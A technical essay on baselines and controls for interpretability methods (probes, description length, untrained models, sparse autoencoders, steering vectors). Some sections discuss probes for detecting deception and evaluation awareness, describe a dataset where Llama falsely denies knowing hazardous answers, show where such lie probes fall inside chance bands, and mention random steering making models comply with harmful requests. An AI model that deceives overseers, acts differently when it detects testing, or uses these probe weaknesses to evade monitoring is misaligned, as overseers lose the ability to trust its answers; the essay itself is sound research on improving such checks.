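A control task is supposed to measure what the probe can learn by itself. If it measured only that, the score should hardly change when the model behind the activations changes. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting*, using GPT-2 and a copy with random weights. They compared linear and MLP probes with prompting, in which they trained vectors placed before the input and read the answer from the model's next-token prediction. The table gives accuracy in percent on part-of-speech tagging and on the control task, which assigns a random tag to each word type.

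| Method | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Control, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Control, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 45.71 |
| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 35.76 |

Control accuracy fell for every method when the model's weights were random, so it depends on the model as well as the probe. Prompting has the worst selectivity of the three methods, but it is the best when judged by how little it can learn from the random model. There, its accuracy on the real tags was 13.14%, barely above the 12.58% from always guessing the most common tag.

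Li and colleagues take this as evidence against control tasks, but the control task and the random-model test measure different things. Prompting uses the whole model to produce its answer, and a trained model recognises words well, so prompting can memorise a tag for each word. This is a reason to doubt that its 94.28% reflects grammar alone. The random-model result shows that prompting can't learn the tags without a trained network. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations, and it can differ between layers or models just because one of them makes words easier to identify.

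### Why selectivity can be negative

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, trained linear probes for 12 properties at 19 checkpoints during the training of two small language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. For two of the properties, dependency length and dependency depth, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint in both models. Dependency length is the distance and direction from a word to the word it attaches to grammatically, and dependency depth is the number of grammatical links between a word and the root of the sentence.

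The cause is the ambiguity that Pimentel and colleagues complained about. "Dogs" can be next to the word it attaches to or six words away, and it can sit at almost any depth, so knowing the word helps little in predicting the real label. Its control label is the same everywhere, and a linear probe can easily identify the word from the activation. Memorising the control labels is therefore easier than the real task, and the control share is above 1.

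The negative selectivity shows only that word identity is easier to read than sentence structure, not that the models fail to represent sentence structure. Selectivity for both properties rose steadily during training while the control scores barely moved, so the real probes were improving. Wang and colleagues still advise caution in interpreting their results for these two properties.

Their study also contains the opposite distortion. Five of the properties were statistics, such as how often one word follows another, and Wang and colleagues scored these probes by R², the share of variation that the predictions explain. R² is 1 at best and falls below zero when predictions are worse than always guessing the average. The test words and word sequences did not occur in the training data, so the control probes could not reuse anything they had learned in training, and their R² was negative.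 Subtracting these negative scores made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score, and sometimes higher than 1. Treating negative control scores as zero avoids this.

For labels like these, a predictor that uses only the word is often a more informative baseline than random labels. In another test on Pythia-410M, the probe predicted whether an upcoming verb was singular or plural in sentences with distracting nouns of the opposite number. Always guessing the more common answer scored 66.9%, guessing from the last word before the verb scored 84.7%, and the probe scored about 93%. The last word alone gives a control share of 17.8/26.1, or 0.68.

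### Description length: how hard the labels are to learn

Two probes can have the same final accuracy even if one found a simple rule from a few examples and the other needed the whole dataset to memorise its answers. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference by description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A good probe reduces this number because it predicts most labels from the activations, but the description length also includes the bits needed to describe the probe.

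Their online code includes that cost indirectly:

1. Send the first small block of labels without any prediction, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels.
2. Sender and receiver both train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use this probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until no labels remain.

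The total for n labels is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations)

where tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, and pᵢ is the probability from the probe trained on them. Voita and Titov used eleven blocks. The first held 0.1% of the data, and each later one roughly doubled the amount sent so far.

Suppose there are 16 binary labels, split into blocks of 4, 4 and 8. The first block takes 4 bits to encode. On a real task, a probe trained on four examples might assign probability 0.8 to each correct label in the second block, which then takes 4 × 0.32 = 1.3 bits. With eight examples it might reach 0.95 on the last block, which takes 0.6 bits, for a total of 5.9. A control probe might reach only 0.55 on the second block, which takes 3.5 bits, and then also reach 0.95 on the last, for a total of 8.0. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the control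 labels took more data to learn.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment on ELMo with the default two-layer MLP, which has very low selectivity. The table gives test accuracy in percent and online code length in thousands of bits (kbits). Layer 0 holds context-independent word vectors.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy: real | Accuracy: control | Code: real | Code: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
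| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On layer 1 the accuracies differ by 5.6 points, but the control labels take more than five times as many bits, about 0.56 per label against 0.10 for the real labels. A code that ignores the activations would need 5.5 bits per label. On layer 0 selectivity is negative, but the code for the control labels is still 1.7 times as long as the code for the real ones. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on layer 0 with ten probe settings. Accuracy was higher on the control task in eight of them, but the real labels had the shorter code in all ten.

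They also tried a variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and removes hidden units that take more bits to describe than they save. On layer 1, the probe for real tags kept 55 and 35 of the 1,000 units in its two hidden layers, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260. Shrinking the probe by hand, as Hewitt and Liang did, is a rough way to do the same thing.

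Measuring description length removes most of the need to tune the probe, but some problems with control tasks remain. The code length for the control task more than doubles between layers 0 and 2, presumably because words become harder to identify, so it also depends on the activations. Total description length grows with the number of labels, so comparing datasets requires, at a minimum, dividing by that number. The researcher still has to choose a family of probes, as Hewitt and colleagues note.

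### Conditional probing: what a layer adds

Subtracting a baseline's accuracy penalises activations for lacking information that the baseline has. Suppose a probe on word vectors tags 92% of tokens correctly, and some layer encodes a token's tag only when the word itself doesn't determine it. A probe on that layer alone might score 60%, so the layer looks 32 points worse than the baseline. A probe on the layer and the word vectors together might score 99%, which is 7 points above the baseline and shows that the layer adds information the word vectors lack.

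Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, uses the second comparison:

conditional performance = Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0])

B is the baseline vector, φ is the activation, and the brackets join two vectors end to end. The zeros keep the input the same size when the activation is left out. If Perf is the negative of the loss in bits, the result estimates how much the activation adds for that family of probes.

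Hewitt and Liang left open which of two ELMo layers better represents parts of speech. Subtracting the word-vector baseline gives 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. Conditional probing narrows the gap, giving 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer also has the shorter description length, at 96 kbits against 115. This suggests that parts of speech are slightly easier to read from the first layer even after discounting word identity, though Hewitt and colleagues report no margins of error. The second layer's selectivity seems to be higher because word identity is harder to read from it.

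On RoBERTa, plain subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the word fades, while the part that depends on context lasts into much deeper layers. The method made no difference for names and sentiment.

The zeros keep the input the same size, but they give the probe less room to overfit than activations do, because weights on zeros have no effect. When there are few examples, a fairer second run would replace the activation with one from a different example.

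### Labels that belong to a whole prompt

Many questions in AI safety concern a whole prompt or reply, such as whether a statement is true, whether the model is lying, or whether someone is testing it. Each prompt usually occurs only once, so there are no recurring words to assign random labels to. The main danger is that the probe has learned a feature that correlates with the concept. For example, a probe for "this is a test" may have learned to detect multiple-choice formatting, and a control for memorisation can't reveal that. The useful comparison is a null band, the range of scores that predictors with no access to the concept can reach on the same prompts.

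Researchers mostly score such probes by AUROC (short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the ranking score that Mehrafarin and Konstas used. If s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of a random positive and a random negative example, then

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

If three test prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three ordinary prompts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the test prompt scores higher in 8 of the 9 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. An AUROC below 0.5 means that ordinary prompts tend to score higher than test prompts. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so a probe with a high AUROC can still fail in practice. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) describes a lie-detection probe that ranked one set of lies well but flagged none of them at a cut-off that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

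**Shuffled labels.** *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* describes permuting the training labels, leaving the activations and test labels unchanged, and retraining the probe. Repeating this many times shows how high a probe of that type can score by chance on that amount of data. But shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including length and format, so a probe that detects only formatting will easily beat this baseline.

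**Random directions.** Al Zami and colleagues drew 1,000 random directions, scored the same examples along each, and took the central 95% of the resulting AUROCs as the random band. A direction has to score above this band to count as better than chance. The average AUROC of random directions is 0.5 whatever the data, because every direction is as likely as its opposite and reversing a direction turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. Only the spread is informative. If researchers pick the better sign or the best layer for the real probe, they need to do the same for the random directions. *Examining Social Attribution* uses a random projection instead, compressing each activation to 64 random combinations of its entries and training a new probe on them. This measures how much information survives compression and doesn't give a chance level.

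Length predictors use only the number of tokens, and format predictors use only features such as answer options and line breaks. They are usually the hardest part of the band to beat because they use real differences between the two sets of prompts.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows how much a probe's results can depend on format. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, and earlier probes for it were trained to separate benchmark questions from ordinary chats. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the chats 113, so length alone would have been a strong clue. Devbunova removed this clue by sorting the benchmark questions into 30 length bins and drawing the same number of chats for each bin, then trained a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on chat requests rewritten as benchmark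 questions. The probe labelled 94.5% of these requests as tests, but none of a set of conversational test prompts. A rule based only on format would give 100% and 0%.

When she trained on all four combinations of format and purpose, the error on rewritten chats fell to 7.2% and the probe recognised all the conversational test prompts. This is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because the probe may have learned to recognise the source of the prompts. The conversational test prompts all came from one dialogue dataset, which she used as a stand-in, and the training data included the same sources.

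Matching the prompts beforehand helps with some of this. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its direction from 16 pairs of prompts with the same task, style, length and topic, differing only in whether the wording suggested a test or real use. A direction built this way may still respond to the particular words. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) used matched text as a control for truth probes. Asking the model to judge whether a statement was true changed the direction the probe found, so the paper also tested two other prompts with the same number of tokens. These changed the direction too, though less, so part of the original shift came from simply adding text.

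The wording of a reply can reveal that it is deceptive. In one dataset that Al Zami and colleagues used, a Llama model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question although it has been shown to know it. A rule that checks only whether the reply denies knowledge has an AUROC of 0.916. For a yes/no rule, AUROC is (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate) / 2. The rule catches 125 of the 139 lies, or 90%, so it must wrongly flag about 7% of the honest replies. A probe that scores 0.92 on this dataset could therefore be detecting only whether the reply denies knowledge.

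They therefore kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", which left 78 lies and 112 honest replies on Llama. With groups this small, scores up to about 0.58 are within sampling noise. Their three main deception directions came from the model's activations while it played deceptive and honest characters. At the middle layer, all three fell inside the random band on Llama and Qwen and only reached its edge on Gemma. One of them cleared it on Mistral. A different direction, built to detect whether the model knows the answer, separated the lies from the identically worded honest replies on two models and narrowly on a third. The lies and honest replies still followed different questions, so this test controls for the reply's wording but not for the question's topic.

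A 2026 experiment tested a direction for evaluation awareness in Llama 3.1 8B, computed as the difference in means between prompts framed as tests and prompts framed as real use. Each question appeared in both framings and in both a benchmark and a natural format, and only a short marker phrase distinguished test from use. The direction's AUROC was about 0.99 on new questions with the same framings and about 0.81 on new framings with matched formats. The null band, built from random directions, prompt length and format-only features, reached about 0.64.

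The fair comparison is between the last two figures:

control share = (0.64 − 0.5) / (0.81 − 0.5) = 0.14 / 0.31 = 0.45

Predictors without the concept reproduce 45% of the probe's margin over chance, and the remaining 0.17 of AUROC is evidence that the direction detects the framing. Calculating the margin from an AUROC of 0.99 instead lowers the share to 29%, but only because the probe had already seen those marker phrases in training.

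Comparing layers strengthens the case for testing on new framings. The 0.99 came from layer 24, which scored only 0.635 on the new framings, level with the null band. Layers 8, 12 and 14 scored 0.910, 0.898 and 0.865. If the null is about 0.64 at every layer, the control share is 0.34 at layer 8 and 1.04 at layer 24. Choosing a layer by the usual held-out score would have selected layer 24, where the probe had mostly learned the marker phrases. Choosing by the score on new framings is better, but the best score among many layers will be somewhat too high by luck, so the chosen layer needs a final score on a further set of framings, with the null band recomputed on the same prompts.

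## Comparing with an untrained or randomised model

The untrained-model control replaces the model's weights with random numbers and trains a new probe on the resulting activations, using the original labels. It measures how much of a probe's score comes from the words in the text and the network's architecture, independent of what the model learned in training. A control task instead keeps the trained model and changes the labels.

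### Why a random network has readable activations

A transformer starts by looking up each token's vector in a table of embeddings. Even if the table holds random numbers, "dog" has the same vector in every sentence. Random vectors with hundreds of entries are almost perpendicular to one another, so a classifier can easily tell them apart. The layers only add to a token's vector, so the original is still part of the sum many layers later. Given enough labelled examples, a probe can learn a tag for each vector, just as it learns the random labels of a control task.

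Random attention also carries information about position. Most language models are causal, meaning that each token's attention module reads only that token and earlier ones. With small random weights, the module gives all of them almost equal importance, so its output is roughly an average of the vectors so far, multiplied by random matrices. Averaging m independent random vectors divides their variance by m. Chi, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models*, derive the variance of each entry of the output at position m:

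variance ≈ d²σ⁴ / m

If an activation has d = 768 entries and the random weights have standard deviation σ = 0.02, the variance of the output is 0.094 at the first token and 0.00094 at the hundredth, so the size of the output indicates the token's position.

Chi and colleagues tested this on a random network with no positional embeddings, given random vectors instead of words. On inputs of 512 tokens, always guessing the middle position gives an average error of 128 positions. A small MLP probe did better, and improved as the network got deeper. Late positions were harder to predict because 1/m changes little when m is large. Models such as BERT lack this signal because every token attends to the whole text and so averages the same vectors.

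A second clue is that neighbouring tokens average nearly the same vectors. If attention is exactly even and the inputs are independent, the outputs at positions m and n (m < n) have a cosine similarity of √(m/n), which is 0.995 for positions 100 and 101 and 0.5 for positions 100 and 400. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) reports this similarity between neighbours from the first attention layer onwards, for several weight initialisation schemes. A probe that can succeed using position alone may therefore do well on an untrained network.

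### The first untrained baselines

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, extended the untrained baseline to probes of individual words. They credit Conneau and colleagues, who had used random networks as baselines for sentence vectors, and reservoir computing, an older field in which researchers leave a recurrent network random and train only the classifier on top of it. Zhang and Bowman trained LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, on several tasks and compared them with an LSTM left at its random initial weights. An MLP probe then predicted each word's part of speech or its "supertag", one of 1,327 categories that describe how a word combines with its neighbours.

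The table gives accuracies in percent for the untrained network and for a language model trained on 63 million sentences, each at its better layer. The lookup column gives the accuracy of assigning each word its most common tag in the probe's training data. The control share uses that accuracy as its baseline instead of chance, so it covers only what the activations add beyond the word's identity.

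| Task | Probe training data | Lookup | Untrained | Trained | Control share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | All | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.9 | 0.54 |
| | 10% | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.1 | 0.25 |
| | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 | −0.56 |
| Supertag | All | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 0.64 |
| | 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 0.40 |
| | 1% | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 | −0.06 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, the untrained network reproduces more than half of the gain over the lookup. With 1% of the data, the untrained network does worse than the lookup, while the trained model loses only 2 points on part-of-speech tagging. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was identifying the neighbouring words and memorising which combinations went with which tags, which takes many examples. To check, they trained probes to predict a word a few places away, chosen from about 1,000 fairly common words. The untrained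 network beat every trained one on this task. Training had evidently removed some information about the neighbouring words, so the trained model's lead on tagging can't be explained by it retaining more of that information.

The control also helps test claims about layers. Earlier work had found that the first layer of translation models beats the second on part-of-speech tagging. The untrained network showed the same pattern, scoring 93.7 on the first layer and 90.5 on the second, so a difference between layers may come from the architecture.

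### Ways to randomise a model

Researchers randomise models in several ways, and each removes something different.

| Method | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| Use the weights from before training | The architecture and the original scale of the weights | Everything learned, including how large the weights grew |
| Redraw all weights, matching each matrix's mean and variance | The architecture and the typical size of the trained weights | The learned arrangement, including the word vectors |
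| Redraw all but the embeddings | The same, plus the learned word vectors | Whatever the layers above had learned |
| Shuffle the weights within each matrix | Every value, including unusually large ones | The learned arrangement |
| Keep the trained weights but give every token a fresh random vector | Everything learned | The identity of the words |

Only the first two methods, and the shuffle if it includes the embeddings, test whether a result depends on training. Trained embeddings already place related words near one another, so a sentiment probe could do well even with random layers above them. Keeping the trained embeddings tests a narrower claim, that the later layers compute something the word vectors don't contain. The last method provides a floor by showing how a measure behaves when the input carries no information about words.

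For a fair comparison, the random network needs its own probe, tuned separately. The researcher should also rescale the activations, because the effect of a penalty on the probe's weights depends on their scale. One random initialisation is often enough when there is plenty of data. Zhang and Bowman's two untrained networks differed by at most 0.2 points with all the probe data, but by up to 1.1 points with 1% of it.

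### How much of a probe's score survives

Li and colleagues ran an untrained-model control on five tasks in their GPT-2 experiments. The table gives their MLP probe's accuracy in percent. The control share is measured relative to the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

| Task | Commonest label | Random GPT-2 | Trained GPT-2 | Control share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 12.58 | 47.89 | 94.01 | 0.43 |
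| Type of phrase | 35.66 | 45.24 | 82.09 | 0.21 |
| Type of named entity | 15.91 | 35.87 | 88.43 | 0.28 |
| Role in the sentence's action | 33.36 | 53.05 | 84.13 | 0.39 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 78.33 | 78.33 | 87.05 | 0.00 |

The control share in the last row depends heavily on the chance level. The right figure is 0, because the probe on the random model had only learned to give the more common answer. Setting chance at 50%, on the grounds that the task has two answers, would give 28.33/37.05, or 0.76.

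*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a suite of tests for sparse autoencoders, reports that probes on the activations of Pythia-1B were 94% accurate, while probes on the same model before any training were 84% accurate. The tasks were 35 yes/no questions about whole texts, on subjects such as the profession in a biography, the topic of a news story or the programming language of some code. The benchmark averages the activations over the tokens of each text. In a random network, this average mostly reflects which words the text contains, and word counts alone probably predict most of these labels well.

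Karvonen and colleagues don't state a chance level, and their tasks compare one class with up to four others. If only a fifth of the test examples were positive, always answering "no" would score 80%. Later work with the same benchmark settles the matter indirectly. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give 50% as the score for random guessing. One of their SAEs also failed completely in training and explained none of the variation in the activations, and a probe on its features scored exactly 0.500. A probe with nothing to read gives the commonest label, so the two answers must be equally common in the test sets. Then

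control share = (84 − 50) / (94 − 50) = 34/44 = 0.77

The random model reproduces about 77% of the trained model's margin over chance. The trained model's 94% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that Pythia-1B learned to represent these topics, although training did add 10 points, cutting the error rate from 16% to 6%. If chance were 80%, the random model's share of the margin would be 4/14, or about 29%.

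### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers often judge the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by automated interpretability. A language model reads texts on which a feature is active, writes an explanation of the feature, and uses it to predict where the feature is active in other texts. If the predictions are good, the feature counts as interpretable.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on five Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used every method in the earlier table except shuffling. They trained a separate SAE on 100 million tokens of web text for each tested layer of each version of a model, and drew 100 features at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and then judged which examples correctly marked the tokens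 that activated the feature. The score is an AUROC, so 0.5 is chance.

On the largest model, the average scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the version with fresh noise for every token stayed near chance. Heap and colleagues plot these averages instead of tabulating them, but they also give scores for a sample of individual features. Sixteen features from the trained model scored between 0.63 and 0.99, with an average of 0.85, and five from the noise version scored between 0.46 and 0.57. The randomised models came close to the trained one on several other standard measures, such as how well the SAE reconstructs the activations. SAEs trained on ten times as much text gave similar results.

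The randomised versions of the 70-million-parameter model scored noticeably lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Two earlier studies had also found clear differences, one on single-layer transformers and one on transformers that play chess.

An SAE can find features in a random network's activations because text is sparse, meaning any one word or topic appears in only a small part of it. Suppose an activation is x = Dz + noise, where z lists a few active features and D holds their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z + W·noise, which has the same few active features with new directions. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs look sparser than they were, but they leave open which effect matters more.

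The features themselves do differ. In the randomised models, most respond to only one token or a few. One feature fires on "Stark" in the names of the Starkville orchestra, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but the automatic explanation describes it as nouns for people or things with authority over something. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some features were both widely spread and well explained. In the randomised models, the spread didn't grow, and widely spread features tended to have poor explanations. A feature that responds consistently to many different words is therefore better evidence of learning than a high average score. Heap and colleagues conclude that the scores are useful but insufficient, and explicitly don't claim that SAEs find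 nothing learned in trained models.

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the comparison with their own tests, using one set of SAEs trained on layer 10 of Pythia-1B and another trained on the same layer before the model itself was trained. The trained model's SAEs did much better at probing with a few features and at removing an unwanted cue from a classifier, such as gender from a classifier of professions. They were only slightly ahead on automated interpretability, which agrees with Heap and colleagues' main finding, though the scoring method was different.

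The random model scored higher than the trained one on one test, targeted probe perturbation. This test deletes the features most relevant to one class, such as "dentist", and checks whether the probe for that class gets worse while the probes for other classes don't. Karvonen and colleagues warn against reading much into the result, because the test measures changes within one model and the random model's probes start from a much lower accuracy. That is a fair reason not to compare the scores, but it doesn't explain why the random model's was higher, since a probe with lower accuracy has less room to fall. One possible explanation is that a random network's features stand for single words, and deleting a word like "dental" harms only one class. If so, a high score on this test can come from separating words without separating concepts.

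### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues keep the language model trained and randomise the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which decides how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. They trained three restricted versions:

- In the frozen-decoder version, the directions are random and stay fixed.
- The soft-frozen version lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.
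- The frozen-encoder version fixes the random weights that decide when each feature is active, and learns only the thresholds and the directions.

If the usual tests detect learned features, a fully trained SAE should beat all three easily. The table gives results for one SAE design at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three random seeds. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant feature. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

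| SAE | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues describe the baselines as matching trained SAEs. Their headline comparisons for probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72) use whichever baseline did best on each test. For probing, where chance is 0.5, the control shares are 0.87 for the frozen decoder, 0.72 for the soft-frozen one and 0.62 for the frozen encoder.

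Their significance tests give less support to the word "matching". They compared five frozen variants with the full SAE for two designs at three model layers, which gives 30 comparisons per measure. The full SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on probing and in 20 on editing. The difference was therefore not significant in 19 of the 60 probing and editing comparisons, or 32%, although they report roughly a quarter. With three seeds per variant, the lack of a significant difference is also weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good.

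Ten of those 19 comparisons use the soft-frozen decoder, which is less random than its name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 to any learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is a strong alignment in a space of 2,304 dimensions, where random directions are almost perpendicular. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has almost no chance of being close to a given true feature, but partial alignment may be enough for these tests. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which allows an alignment of only about 0.3, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. These falls are small, so the criticism weakens their result but doesn't overturn it.

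The editing test has a separate problem at the other two layers studied, where frozen SAEs come close to trained ones mainly because no SAE does much better than making no edit. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. Fully trained SAEs scored only about 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.53 at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The SAE that had failed in training scored 0.485 on Llama.

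Their stronger evidence comes from artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, four SAE designs each explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct its data well even when most of its features are wrong.

Korznikov and colleagues say explicitly that their findings are a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and looking at the gap on each test separately. Karvonen and colleagues found more favourable results, with SAEs clearly doing better on a trained model than on a random one in most tests that use labelled concepts. They also report that probing raw entries of the activations at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B scores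 0.65. If 0.65 replaces 0.5 as the starting point, the control share drops to 0.59 for the frozen decoder and 0.13 for the soft-frozen decoder, and is negative for the frozen encoder. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate experiments. The two groups' evidence is compatible. SAEs do learn something from a trained model, but the absolute scores greatly overstate how much.

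### Why the control rarely suits steering

An untrained model predicts the next token almost at random, so it can't refuse a request, flatter a user or answer a question. A steering vector therefore has no such behaviour to change. Heap and colleagues had a similar problem with a standard SAE test that measures how much worse the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations. They note that the test is meaningful only for the trained model, since the random models predict badly either way. Karvonen and colleagues dropped their test of removing knowledge from a model for a similar reason.

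The control would also be too easy to pass. Like steering, the prompting method of Li and colleagues works through the model's own predictions. On the random GPT-2, it did no better than always guessing the most common label on three of five tasks, and barely better on the other two. They suggest that noise in a random network may prevent the method from learning, and any method that works through the model's output would have the same problem. The control share could then be near 0 because the random model is broken, whether or not the steering vector is specific.

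Adding a vector built from a random model's activations to the trained model is little more than a random perturbation, because directions in the two networks have unrelated meanings. A useful steering control has to keep the trained model and replace the vector.

Researchers can still use an untrained model to test one part of a steering claim. They often support a difference-in-means vector by showing that it separates two sets of texts, such as honest and dishonest statements. They can compute a vector the same way in the untrained model and measure how well it separates new texts. If it does nearly as well, the wording of the texts is enough to explain the separation, and the only remaining evidence that the trained model represents honesty is the original vector's effect on behaviour.

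## Matching the size of a steering vector and its control

A control vector that is much shorter than the steering vector may have less effect for that reason alone, so researchers give the two vectors the same norm. This is a sensible minimum, but vectors of equal norm can still differ in how far they turn the activation or how much they damage the model's output, because these effects also depend on direction.

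### Where a random direction points

The squared entries of a length-1 vector in d dimensions add up to 1. If the vector is isotropic, meaning that every direction is equally likely, each squared entry has the same average, 1/d, so a typical entry has size about 1/√d. The vector's component along any fixed direction, such as an honesty direction, has the same typical size because an isotropic vector has no preferred axes.

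Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) study Qwen3.5-9B, among other models, in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. Its activations have 4,096 entries, as do those of Llama 3.1 8B. At that width, the component of a random unit vector along a fixed direction has a typical size of 1/64, or 0.016. Fewer than three random unit vectors in a thousand have a component larger than 0.047 in absolute value along that direction.

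The same argument applies to subspaces. An m-dimensional subspace has m perpendicular axes, and a random unit vector has, on average, 1/d of its squared length along each, so an average fraction m/d of its squared length lies in the subspace. At d = 4,096, that is about 0.2% for an eight-dimensional subspace.

A steering effect can depend on a very small subspace. In their work on steering and answer letters, Gao and colleagues identified up to 16 directions per model that most affected its choice between the letters. The part of the steering vector in the subspace of these directions had 15.4% of the vector's squared length and kept 96.3% of its pull towards the original letters. Their narrowest models have 3,584 dimensions, so a random vector would on average have at most 16/3,584, or 0.45%, of its squared length in that subspace. The steering vector's share was at least 34 times as large.

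### What the push does to an activation

If a vector is perpendicular to an activation and k times as long, adding it multiplies the activation's length by √(1 + k²), by Pythagoras, and turns the activation by arctan k. With k = 0.75, the activation becomes 1.25 times as long and turns by about 37 degrees. Random vectors are almost perpendicular to any activation, so these figures are nearly exact for them. The table gives lengths as multiples of the activation's original length, for d = 4,096.

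| Length of random push | Angle turned | New length | Share of squared length that is new | Typical shift along one fixed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 1.005 | 1% | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 14° | 1.03 | 6% | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 1.12 | 20% | 0.008 |
| 0.75 | 37° | 1.25 | 36% | 0.012 |
| 1 | 45° | 1.41 | 50% | 0.016 |

A steering vector of length 0.75 that points exactly along a concept's direction shifts the activation by 0.75 along that direction. A random vector of the same length typically shifts the activation by only 0.012 along any one concept's direction, which is 64 times less.

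A random push can still disturb the whole computation. A transformer rescales an activation to a roughly standard size before most of its modules read it. After a push 0.75 times the activation's length, this rescaling shrinks the original activation to 80% of its former size, and noise makes up 36% of the squared length. The later layers' output depends on thousands of components at once, through nonlinear steps, so small errors in all of them can add up. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in random directions has made open models comply with some harmful requests that they otherwise refused.

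### The matching procedure

1. Record the vector that steering adds, αv, at each layer and token.
2. Draw d independent numbers from a standard normal distribution to get a list z, and divide z by its own length. This gives an isotropic direction, which in the words of *SteerCheck* (2026) "preserves nothing but scale".
3. Multiply by the length of the steering vector: u = ‖αv‖ × z/‖z‖.
4. Run the model with u in place of αv, on the same prompts, at the same layers and tokens, and with the same sampling settings.
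5. For both vectors, measure how far the activations turned, how much longer they became, and how much worse the model predicts unrelated text.
6. Repeat with other draws, and at every strength tried for the steering vector.

The division in step 2 is easy to forget. At d = 4,096, z has a length of about 64. If the steering vector αv has length 12, adding z itself makes the control more than five times too long.

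The formula in step 3 works for any replacement vector, not only a random one. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) uses it to compare two ways of building a steering vector, rescaling one vector at each layer to the length of the difference-in-means vector at that layer.

### Raw length or a fraction of the activation

In the usual formula, x + αv, the push has length α‖v‖. The strength α therefore means little without the length of v, and difference-in-means vectors vary a great deal in length. The vector is the average of many differences, one for each pair of contrasting examples. If the differences point the same way, the average is about as long as each of them. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel. When all the differences have the same length L,

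‖v‖ = L × (average cosine similarity between the differences and v)

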